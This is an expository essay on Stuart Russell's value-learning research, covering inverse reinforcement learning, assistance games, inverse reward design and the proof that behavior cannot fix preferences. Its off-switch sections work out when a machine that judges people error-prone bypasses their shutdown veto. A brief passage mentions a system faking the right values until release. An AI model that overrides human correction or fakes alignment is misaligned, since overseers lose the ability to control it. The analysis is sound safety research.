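# Stuart Russell's value learning program and the limits of inferring preferences from behavior

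## Russell's proposal and the comparison with faces

Value learning is a line of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines that infer what people want from evidence, rather than pursue an objective written down by a designer, as most machines do. Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and heads Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In Russell's version, the evidence is mainly behavior, meaning what people choose and avoid. But people also choose badly, and in 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that observing behavior alone is not enough to distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes that person makes. How much the proof matters in practice is less clear, because AI systems already learn many things that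 nobody can define, and human values may be another.

Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, made this hopeful suggestion in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. She wrote that if an AI learned her values as well as AI learns what faces look like, it would plausibly carry them out better than she does. She was partly responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile", meaning that if a description of human values left out one ingredient, such as boredom, the ideal future might turn out to be a single perfect moment on repeat. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet an image generator that has learned from photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might.

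Grace uses *d* for the distance between the values people try to train into a system and the values it ends up with. Having too few examples would make *d* larger, and so would a system that understood its situation and faked the right values until its makers released it. If developers can avoid the faking, she expects *d* to be very small and to shrink with more data. She doesn't think it has to reach zero, because people's values already differ from one another, and a machine with values inside that range might be no worse than a stranger in charge.

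All this assumes that values come with training examples as faces do. A photograph of a face is a sample of what the system has to learn, but a choice reflects ignorance, habit and the available options as well as the person's values. Grace's own sentence depends on this difference. If a machine could carry out her values better than she does, her conduct must fall short of them somewhere, and a machine that copied her conduct perfectly would fall short in the same places. To do better, it has to know which of her choices to copy and which to correct. More examples will certainly make the copy more accurate, but it is much less obvious that they will also show which choices to correct.

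### Learning a preference from behavior

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, explains Russell's idea with a robot that watches a person's morning routine, learns how much she values coffee, and then makes it without being asked. Her *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much she wants it, which might be 2 for coffee, 1 for tea and 0 for nothing. Her *policy* is a full description of what she does in every situation, including rare ones, such as drinking tea when she has a cold and neither drink before a blood test. The robot sees only parts of the policy and never sees the reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Russell proposed in 1998, infers the reward function from the policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine receives rewards and finds the behavior that earns them.

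The robot begins with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Suppose it gives even odds to coffee and tea as her favorite. It also needs an assumption about how her preference affects her choices, so suppose it assumes that each morning, independently, she has a four-in-five chance of picking her favorite. One morning of coffee raises the probability that she prefers coffee to 80 percent. Three in a row raise it to about 98 percent (0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³)). This updated belief is the *posterior*. The designer had to supply the four-in-five figure because the robot didn't learn it from those three mornings.

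Russell prefers to call what the robot learns "preferences". *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels's column in the magazine Noema, reprints a passage from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* in which Russell complains about confusion over the word "values". Readers kept asking whose values he meant to install, but he didn't mean to install any. In the technical sense, value covers how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", and the machine would keep a separate and admittedly uncertain model of each person. This answers the worry about a single official morality but does nothing about the four out of five, which the robot now needs for every person it serves.

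### Why Russell rejects fixed objectives

Russell wants to replace what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine optimizes it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) grants that this has worked increasingly well, but expects it to become untenable in real-world use because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. More capable machines make the problem worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will take steps in advance to secure it, including acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. His everyday example is social media, where an algorithm that picks posts to maximize clicks can show people what they like or change them until their clicks are easier to predict. The objective allows the second method even though nobody asked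 for it.

Russell traces the mistake to a definition of intelligence. Under this definition, people are intelligent when their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives. AI researchers applied it to machines, which have no objectives of their own. *Human Compatible* proposes three principles instead. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as far as it can. It should start out unsure what those preferences are, and whatever it learns about them should ultimately come from human behavior. Behavior here includes speech, so an instruction is evidence of what the speaker wants, but not conclusive evidence.

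The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about the objective, would change nothing by itself. A machine that could never learn more about the objective might as well average over the possibilities and pursue that average as a fixed objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that this shortcut fails when further evidence may arrive, because it can then be worth waiting for. Russell uses the term *assistance game* for the resulting setting, in which a machine serves a person whose reward function it does not know. The first formal version was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). An assistance game differs from plain IRL because the person knows the machine is there and may act to teach it.

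### The off-switch game

One result from this setting concerns whether a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) considers a machine that is trying to serve a person but does not know how good its planned action would be for her. The machine moves first. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

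Suppose an action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. She knows which value is correct, but the machine has only the probabilities.

| What the machine does | If the action is worth +2 | If the action is worth −1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a faultless person | +2 | 0 | 1.2 |
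| Waits for a person who errs at rate *p* | 2(1 − *p*) | −*p* | 1.2 − 1.6*p* |

If the person makes no mistakes, waiting is the machine's best choice. She stops the action exactly when it would have hurt her, which avoids an average loss of 0.4, and the machine gains nothing by disabling the switch because it has the same objective as she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

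If she mistakenly blocks a good action with probability *p* and mistakenly allows a bad one with the same probability, waiting is worth 1.2 − 1.6*p*. That value falls below 0.8 when *p* exceeds 0.25, so a machine that cares only about her welfare then bypasses her.

The cutoff also moves as the machine learns. Suppose it has observed her and now gives the action a 0.9 chance of being good. Acting at once is worth 1.7 and waiting is worth 1.8 − 1.9*p*, so acting is worth more once her error rate *p* exceeds about 0.05. A person who is wrong one time in ten could have stopped the machine before it learned this much, but no longer can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine certain of her preferences defers only if she is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool. The car has enough information about what it should do, and it would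 be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

The example is fair but a little uncomfortable, because the same reasoning applies to any adult the machine mistakes for a toddler. If the machine puts that adult's error rate at 0.3, it will act alone and get 0.8 on average. If her true rate is 0.05, waiting would have been worth 1.12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, but that making it too unsure of itself will leave it of little use.

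A flat error rate is cruder than the model in their paper, where the person is *noisily rational*: she chooses the better option more often, and her errors are random and rarer when more is at stake. A parameter β sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her choices approach coin flips. In the example above, β = 1 means that she blocks the good action about 12 percent of the time and lets the bad one through about 27 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 0.95, and the machine defers. At β = 2 the error rates are 27 and 38 percent, waiting is worth about 0.73, and the machine goes ahead without her. When the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting comes to

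Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's true value, E[π′] is the average steepness, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the value gained from her knowing what she wants, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The last term is the value that would be lost if her veto had nothing to do with her interests, like a lightning strike on the power supply.

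Later work has mostly confirmed this trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown when it knows the person is irrational and is too certain of what she wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

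*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), also co-authored by Russell, relaxes a different assumption. The person is still perfectly rational, but the machine knows things that she does not. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. On version 1.0 the right code is worth +3 and the wrong code −5, because it crashes the machine. On version 2.0 the right code is worth +5 and the wrong code −1. If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 has to refuse because she cannot rule out a crash, and the pair average 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. Giving the person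 more information does not reliably help either, and in some cases the paper constructs, it makes the machine defer less.

People and machines can at least try to share private information, but the error rate, *p*, is harder to learn. In the first example, suppose the person presses the switch. If she never errs, the action was certainly bad. If *p* is 0.25, the probability that it was bad is two thirds. If *p* is 0.5, the press carries no information, and the probability stays at 0.4. Estimating *p* from her past presses would require knowing which were mistakes, and therefore what she wanted. So the case for deference depends on a model of human error that the game takes as given, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only a very simple kind of suboptimality. It cannot represent someone who errs the same way every time.

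### Russell's position in October 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI decided for safety reasons not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell also said that perfect alignment, in which machines know exactly what people want, is unattainable, and that he regrets the term "alignment", which he recalled first using for AI goals in 2014.

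Russell was probably not retreating, though the headline suggests he was. According to InternetUA, he was objecting to the idea that engineers can finish alignment once and then leave the machine to run by itself. He told the story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for and lost his food and family to it. A machine built on the three principles never reaches perfect alignment, and in the off-switch game it leaves the switch working because of its remaining doubt. The machine must still weigh that doubt against an estimate of how often people are wrong, and Russell does not say in the reported remarks where the estimate would come from. He was more specific about policy, criticizing a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development and calling instead for compulsory government certification of models before release, similar to what airliners need before they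 carry passengers.

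## Two Berkeley examples: a teaching game and a robot that meets lava

The off-switch game starts with a machine that already has some belief about what a person wants. Two other papers from Russell's group at Berkeley describe how a machine could form that belief. In one, a person teaches a robot by acting in front of it. In the other, a person writes an incomplete reward function, and the robot treats it as a clue to what she meant.

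### The teaching game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in using plain IRL to serve people. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot pursue her reward instead. The harder problem is that IRL assumes she acts as if nobody were watching. Making one cup efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee, and a good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is.

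CIRL therefore treats learning as a game between a person and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. It also has a reward function with a parameter θ, a prior over θ and the starting state, and a discount factor for later rewards. At the start, θ is drawn from the prior, which both players know, but only the person sees its value. On each turn they see the state, act, observe each other's actions, and both receive the person's reward. There is no separate reward for teaching or learning, but the person teaches and the robot learns when doing so raises the shared reward.

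In the paper's example, the two make office supplies. Here θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much she prefers paperclips, so *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. IRL assumes she will do this, and roboticists call it an expert demonstration. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

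The same calculation shows for which values of θ she should make one of each. Over both turns, making one of each leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92. Making two paperclips leads to 92θ, which is less than 51 when θ is below 51/92. So she makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), whereas an expert demonstrator would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Given her choices, the robot has no reason to change its replies. With a uniform prior, θ averages 0.5 after one of each and about 0.22 after two staples, so the robot's best replies are still 50 of each and 90 staples, respectively.

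The paper also mentions cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3 to illustrate a separate point about how the robot uses its belief. If she made two staples whenever θ was below 1/3, the robot, on seeing two staples, should act as though θ were 1/6, the average of the values still possible.

All of this requires the robot to know how she chooses. If θ is really 0.2 and she makes one of each because she likes making matching sets, the robot will make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her. Making 90 staples would have been worth 72.

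Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching on a larger problem, in which a simulated person steers a robot around a grid. She steers for the first half of the time while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself, using IRL to estimate which parts of the grid she values. An expert demonstrator drives straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. In the paper's example, which has two good areas, a teaching demonstrator visits both. The researchers drew 500 sets of reward weights for grids with 3 and with 10 features, and compared the two styles on each. Teaching produced lower *regret*, the reward lost by acting on a wrong idea of what the person wants, and did better on two other measures of how well the robot had understood her.

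They also varied how rational the robot took her to be, using a parameter λ that runs from 0 for random behavior to infinity for perfect choice. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At λ = 0, the robot can learn nothing from her actions. At very high λ, the robot expects her to take the best path, but many reward functions share the same best path, so she can't show which one is hers. If the robot assumes some noise, she can communicate more, because it can use how strongly a path favors one reward function over another to infer which is hers.

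### When people don't teach as expected

Real people may not know that they are supposed to be teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a teacher for someone behaving normally or the reverse. They call a robot *literal* if it expects normal behavior and *pedagogic* if it expects teaching. They proved that a pedagogic robot with a person behaving normally never does better than a literal robot with a teacher. A person teaches because it improves the result with a literal robot, so a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone behaving normally. A literal robot is also, by definition, the best partner for someone behaving normally, so a pedagogic robot can do no better with that person.

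The pedagogic robot looked even worse on experimental data. Sixty online participants had moved through grids where each color of tile was either safe or lost them two points, and the experimenters had told some of them that a learner would see their path. The literal robot worked out the safe colors at least as accurately as the pedagogic one, even from the people who were trying to teach, though the difference in that group was not statistically significant. Only 70 percent of those would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. That explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot still came out ahead in a simulation with the same mixture of people.

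Milli and Dragan show that giving the robot a model that better predicts people's behavior can make it worse at inferring their rewards. A good predictor has to match how often people take each action, but inference depends on how much likelier an action is under one reward function than under another.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) is more favorable to robots that expect teaching. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have one more each to place. The person wants either an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a second shape, which needs both at the side. Suppose she wants the second shape, but the robot starts out 75 percent sure she wants the L. If she places her block on top, the robot completes the L. If she places it at the side, a robot that thinks she is acting alone raises its probability for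 the second shape only from 25 to 40 percent, since someone building an L might also have started at the side, and it still completes the L. Whenever its initial confidence in the L is above two thirds, such a robot completes the L whatever she does.

A robot that expects to be taught assumes that someone who wanted the L would have placed her block on top to make that clear. It therefore takes a block at the side as a request for the second shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and signaling carries no penalty. They argue that such a robot is easier to steer even if its model of her is inaccurate. That is true of the person in their example, but if someone who wants an L casually starts at the side, this robot gets the shape wrong where the literal robot would have got it right. They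 ran no study with people, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

### From paperclips to Minecraft

Finding the best pair of policies in a CIRL game is hard even for a computer that controls both players, and earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. The player sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the player does. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns the pair a point, and each wrong one loses them a point.

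A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant's early guesses about the house were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the house and the player's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses those predictions to choose what to build. With a simulated player, its assistant built about 26 percent of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3 percent and saved the player four actions.

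Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant, with an expert human helper, and alone, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove similar ones.

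Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated players for training the assistant. Two of them chose actions to maximize reward, one with random noise like the person in the off-switch game. Both built much faster than people do and predicted real players' moves badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best simulated players imitated people but also planned ahead. The imitation data came from only 18 recorded sessions with five people, which suggests that a realistic model of human behavior may be feasible.

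Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models this way too. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language-model assistants without further training. The assistant lists several things a user might mean by an ambiguous request and predicts how the user would answer a clarifying question. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, against 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, it often calculated that asking first was not worthwhile. A language model played the users, with preferences set by the experimenters.

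CIRL assumes that the person knows her own reward function, that it doesn't change during the game, and that the robot knows how she turns it into actions. AssistanceZero replaces the last assumption with a model learned from data, which is real progress. But Laidlaw and colleagues could learn how people build because they had assigned the houses and could check each block against a blueprint to see whether it was a mistake. No such record exists of what a person wants from her career, so recordings of her at work don't show which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns whether behavior alone could ever show this.

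### A robot that meets lava

People also tell machines what they want by writing down a reward function, as in Russell's standard model. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. Her test ground has only dirt and grass, and she picks rewards that work well there. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought about, and may drive in if it takes her reward function literally.

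What Alice wrote is a *proxy reward*, the reward function a designer writes down, as opposed to the one she means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as evidence about what she wanted in the training setting. They assume that she is likelier to choose a proxy if it leads to behavior there that is good by her true standards:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)]).

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote for features such as dirt and grass, w\* is the list she intended, and M is the training setting. ξ is the path the robot takes in M when it follows w̃, φ(ξ) counts how much of each feature the path contains, and E is the average over paths. β measures how good a designer Alice is, so a higher β means fewer errors, whereas in the off-switch game it means more. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior over w\* to get its posterior.

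No path in training contains lava, so its entry in φ(ξ) is always zero. Whatever weight Alice would give lava is multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the likelihood of her proxy. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading her reward function doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. The robot does learn about dirt and grass, and testing for longer on the same ground would teach it more about them but nothing about lava.

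Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava having a reward weight of −1, 0 or +1. The short route crosses two lava cells, and a detour reduces the reward by 0.4.

| Route | Lava weight −1 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Detour | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

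A robot that plans for the average case drives across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case outcome, which is the detour.

The robot's choice also depends on what counts as zero, as they point out in an appendix. In the table, ordinary ground scores zero. If the robot instead scored everything relative to crossing the lava, crossing would be worth 0 under every weight, and the detour would be worth 1.6, −0.4 or −2.4. The detour would then have the lower worst case, so the robot would cross. Planning by averages doesn't have this problem, because shifting the zero moves both averages equally. In their tests, the reference point that worked best was the average mix of features from training, which sends the robot back toward familiar ground when it is unsure.

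Their experiment, Lavaland, used training maps of 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and test maps where 5 percent of the cells were lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a labeled feature for each terrain. One of these tested whether a misleading sensor could fool the robot, by having lava produce the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on another. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava label and received each cell as 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The experiment measured how often the robot entered lava.

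Inverse reward design with worst-case planning did much better than a robot that took the proxy literally. It did nearly as well when Alice's rewards applied directly to the 50 numbers as with labeled terrain. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, and on most maps it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

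Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava. They also assume that rewards are linear (a weighted sum of features), so the method can't be expected to work if no such sum comes close to what Alice wants. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask her questions.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, did this with simulated designers. In their example, Alice adjusts a flight-shopping assistant until it picks the best flight, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. The assistant then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which reveals a dislike of overnight flights that the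 assistant couldn't have inferred from the best flight alone. Questions like this greatly reduced regret in new settings, but they couldn't supply a weight for a feature missing from the training setting. Mindermann and colleagues give Lavaland as the example.

A more recent method drops the prior and plans for the worst case directly. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward function with a given correlation with the proxy in the situations an existing policy visits. In situations it never visits, nothing limits how bad the true reward might be, so the lava problem returns in a stronger form. Across five test environments, including traffic control and blood-sugar management, their policies had better worst-case results than those of an earlier method. They acknowledge that this caution can be excessive,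 and they reduce it by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. That version's advantage shrinks when the true reward depends on features outside that list. Someone also has to choose the correlation, and Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to do it.

For inverse reward design, the corresponding number is β, which reflects the method's main assumption that Alice is a fairly good designer whose errors are unsystematic. In one of the paper's approximations, β acts as a number of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in training under her proxy, then learns as if she had shown it that behavior β times. If Alice always overrates speed, the robot counts that bias β times. A higher β means the robot assumes she is a better designer, so it becomes more confident that she wants speed.

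## The proof that behavior and simplicity do not fix preferences

A robot could not be certain of a person's reward function from her behavior, even if she had no biases. Some of this uncertainty is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change which outcomes she prefers.

Other changes move rewards around in time. Suppose a woman takes the overnight train to visit her sister, and a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 of the same reward today to her. A second reward function could match her real one except that it charges her 9 for boarding and pays her 10 for the day at her sister's. The 10 is worth 9 to her when she boards, so the two cancel and she travels just as often. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the general form:

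r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)].

Here s is her situation, a is her action, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount (0.9 in the example), and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. In a fixed environment, two reward functions give a noisily rational person the same policy exactly when they differ in this way, so no amount of data on that policy can distinguish them.

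A new environment can tell the two reward functions apart. If a strike stops half the trains from leaving, the second function still subtracts 9 for boarding but adds the 10 only half the time, so someone with that reward function would travel less. Economists also use a shortcut. They assume they already know the reward for one action in every situation, such as replacing the engine in a well-known model of bus maintenance. Kang shows that the policy then determines all the other rewards.

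These methods work only if people pursue their rewards competently. Economists and IRL researchers both assume they do, according to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The assumption seems close enough to true for driving. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

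### Three diners who all choose cake

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop the assumption of competence. They describe a person by two unknowns, her reward function R and her *planner* p. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns her reward function into behavior. A *planner-reward pair* is one possible explanation of her, and it fits if running the planner on the reward function produces her policy π, or p(R) = π. They also assume the machine knows her whole policy, so it can predict what she would do in any situation.

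Consider a diner who always picks cake over fruit. At least three explanations fit.

| Diner | What the planner does | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly anti-rational cake hater | Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Creature of habit | Picks cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

The three behave identically in every situation. They even give the same answer when asked whether they like cake, because speech is part of the policy and the cake hater is perverse in speech as well as in eating.

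Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes the example by showing that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Behavior therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Each row of the table has a general version. The first gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. The second reverses the rewards and has the planner pick the lowest. The third has no rewards and a planner that follows the person's policy. These *degenerate pairs* fit all of the person's behavior, but nobody would accept them as a description of her. The first looks sensible for a single dessert, but applied to her whole life it implies that she wanted every mistake she made,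 including typos and missed trains.

The reversal works on realistic explanations too. If (p, R) fits a person's behavior, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. A careful account in which a mother loves her children but forgets their dentist appointments therefore fits her behavior no better than its reverse, in which she hates them and consistently fails to act on that hatred.

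In terms of probability, the machine needs to know how likely the policy is under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p).

The last factor is a prior over planners, and without one the machine can't calculate anything. The four-in-five assumption served as that prior for the coffee robot. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further assumption.

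Acting on the wrong preferences can lead to large regret. Suppose a machine has to serve this diner, who values one dessert at +1 and the other at −1. If it always serves cake and she hates cake, she gets −1 instead of +1, a regret of 2. If it flips a coin, she gets 0 on average, a regret of 1 whichever she prefers. No plan has a better worst case, because serving cake with probability *q* risks a regret of either 2*q* or 2(1 − *q*), and one of these is always at least 1. This holds even if the machine has watched her eat cake ten thousand times. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. That worst case covers all reward functions, including ones nobody has ever had.

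### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Theorem 1 isn't surprising by itself. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could also continue in any way, but people expect 10 because it follows from a simple rule. A *simplicity prior* makes this habit precise by giving more probability to explanations with shorter descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. In the standard version of the prior, each extra bit halves the probability.

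Suppose the shortest program for the diner's whole policy takes 1,000 bits (all lengths here are invented). Any pair that fits can't be much shorter, because a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy once you add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. A degenerate pair needn't be much longer than the policy. An instruction to ignore the rewards and follow the policy might add 20 bits, for a total of 1,020. So the degenerate pairs are always nearly as short as the shortest pair that fits.

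Now suppose that a pair describing her actual tastes and lapses takes 1,300 bits. The prior then favors each degenerate pair over it by 2²⁸⁰ to 1. Observing more of her behavior would never change these odds, because all of these pairs predict it perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but only for what they call a "reasonable" programming language. In such a language, converting any pair that fits the behavior into a degenerate pair, or into its own mirror image, adds at most a small number of bits. They acknowledge that other languages exist. Someone could design one in which the pair people would accept is the single character 0 and all other pairs are enormously long. But the designer would have to know the right pair already, so the problem of finding it would remain. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable in general.

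Small differences in length also matter under this prior, which makes a 1,000-bit program about a million times as probable as a 1,020-bit one. If the pair people would accept were the shortest explanation, at 1,000 bits, and the degenerate pairs were 20 bits longer, the machine would be almost certain of the right answer. Nothing Armstrong and Mindermann prove rules this out.

The same applies to the negated reward function. They conclude that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative, but they prove only that the two pairs of planner and reward function have similar lengths. If one pair is 10 bits shorter, the prior makes it 1,024 times as probable. The proof doesn't show which pair would be shorter, so the machine might become very confident in either the right reward function or the wrong one.

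### What the conjecture rests on

The case against simplicity therefore depends on the claim that a pair people would accept is much longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Conjecture 9 and argue for it informally. A formal argument would need a formal definition of an acceptable pair, and such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

They first consider how much detail such a pair would need. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable pair must include the size of this bias, and of every other bias, for each person and product. That makes the pair complicated, but the same brain produces the policy, which is complicated too. The argument therefore depends on whether the pair contains information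 that the policy lacks.

Their better argument is that people who agree about the behavior disagree about which parts of it are mistakes. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a famous puzzle about gambles in 1974, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other studies found that Americans and Indians explain the same conduct differently. Picking one pair therefore adds information about the person who picks it. Each independent yes-or-no judgment that behavior leaves open adds about one bit, so 300 such judgments would account for the gap between 1,000 and 1,300 bits.

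Armstrong and Mindermann also cite the long, unsuccessful search by philosophers and economists for a rule that infers preferences from behavior. This is weaker evidence, because physicists also lack a final theory and few of them attribute this to favoring simple theories. The conjecture is unproven but probably true, and the disagreements are the main evidence for it.

Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help. The creature of habit takes no extra time, since its planner never uses the rewards. The pair that rewards whatever the diner does is slower, because its planner has to run her entire policy forty times to find the best of forty desserts. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that this pair and the remaining degenerate one can be nearly as fast if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code, detect that the function is built from her policy, and run that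 policy once.

Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially short. A rule that the two parts must have similar lengths would exclude all three pairs but still allow mixtures, such as a person who acts purely from habit before noon and wants whatever she happens to do after noon.

### Why faces are different

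Grace's comparison with faces fits this case poorly. A face model that has missed the nose draws faces without noses, and comparing them with any new photograph reveals the error. A machine with the wrong planner-reward pair still predicts every choice correctly, even in situations that have never come up, so developers who test its predictions on new behavior will find nothing wrong. The mistake matters only when the machine acts for the diner, for instance by bringing her fruit. She will complain, but her complaint won't reveal her preferences, because all three diners would complain in the same words.

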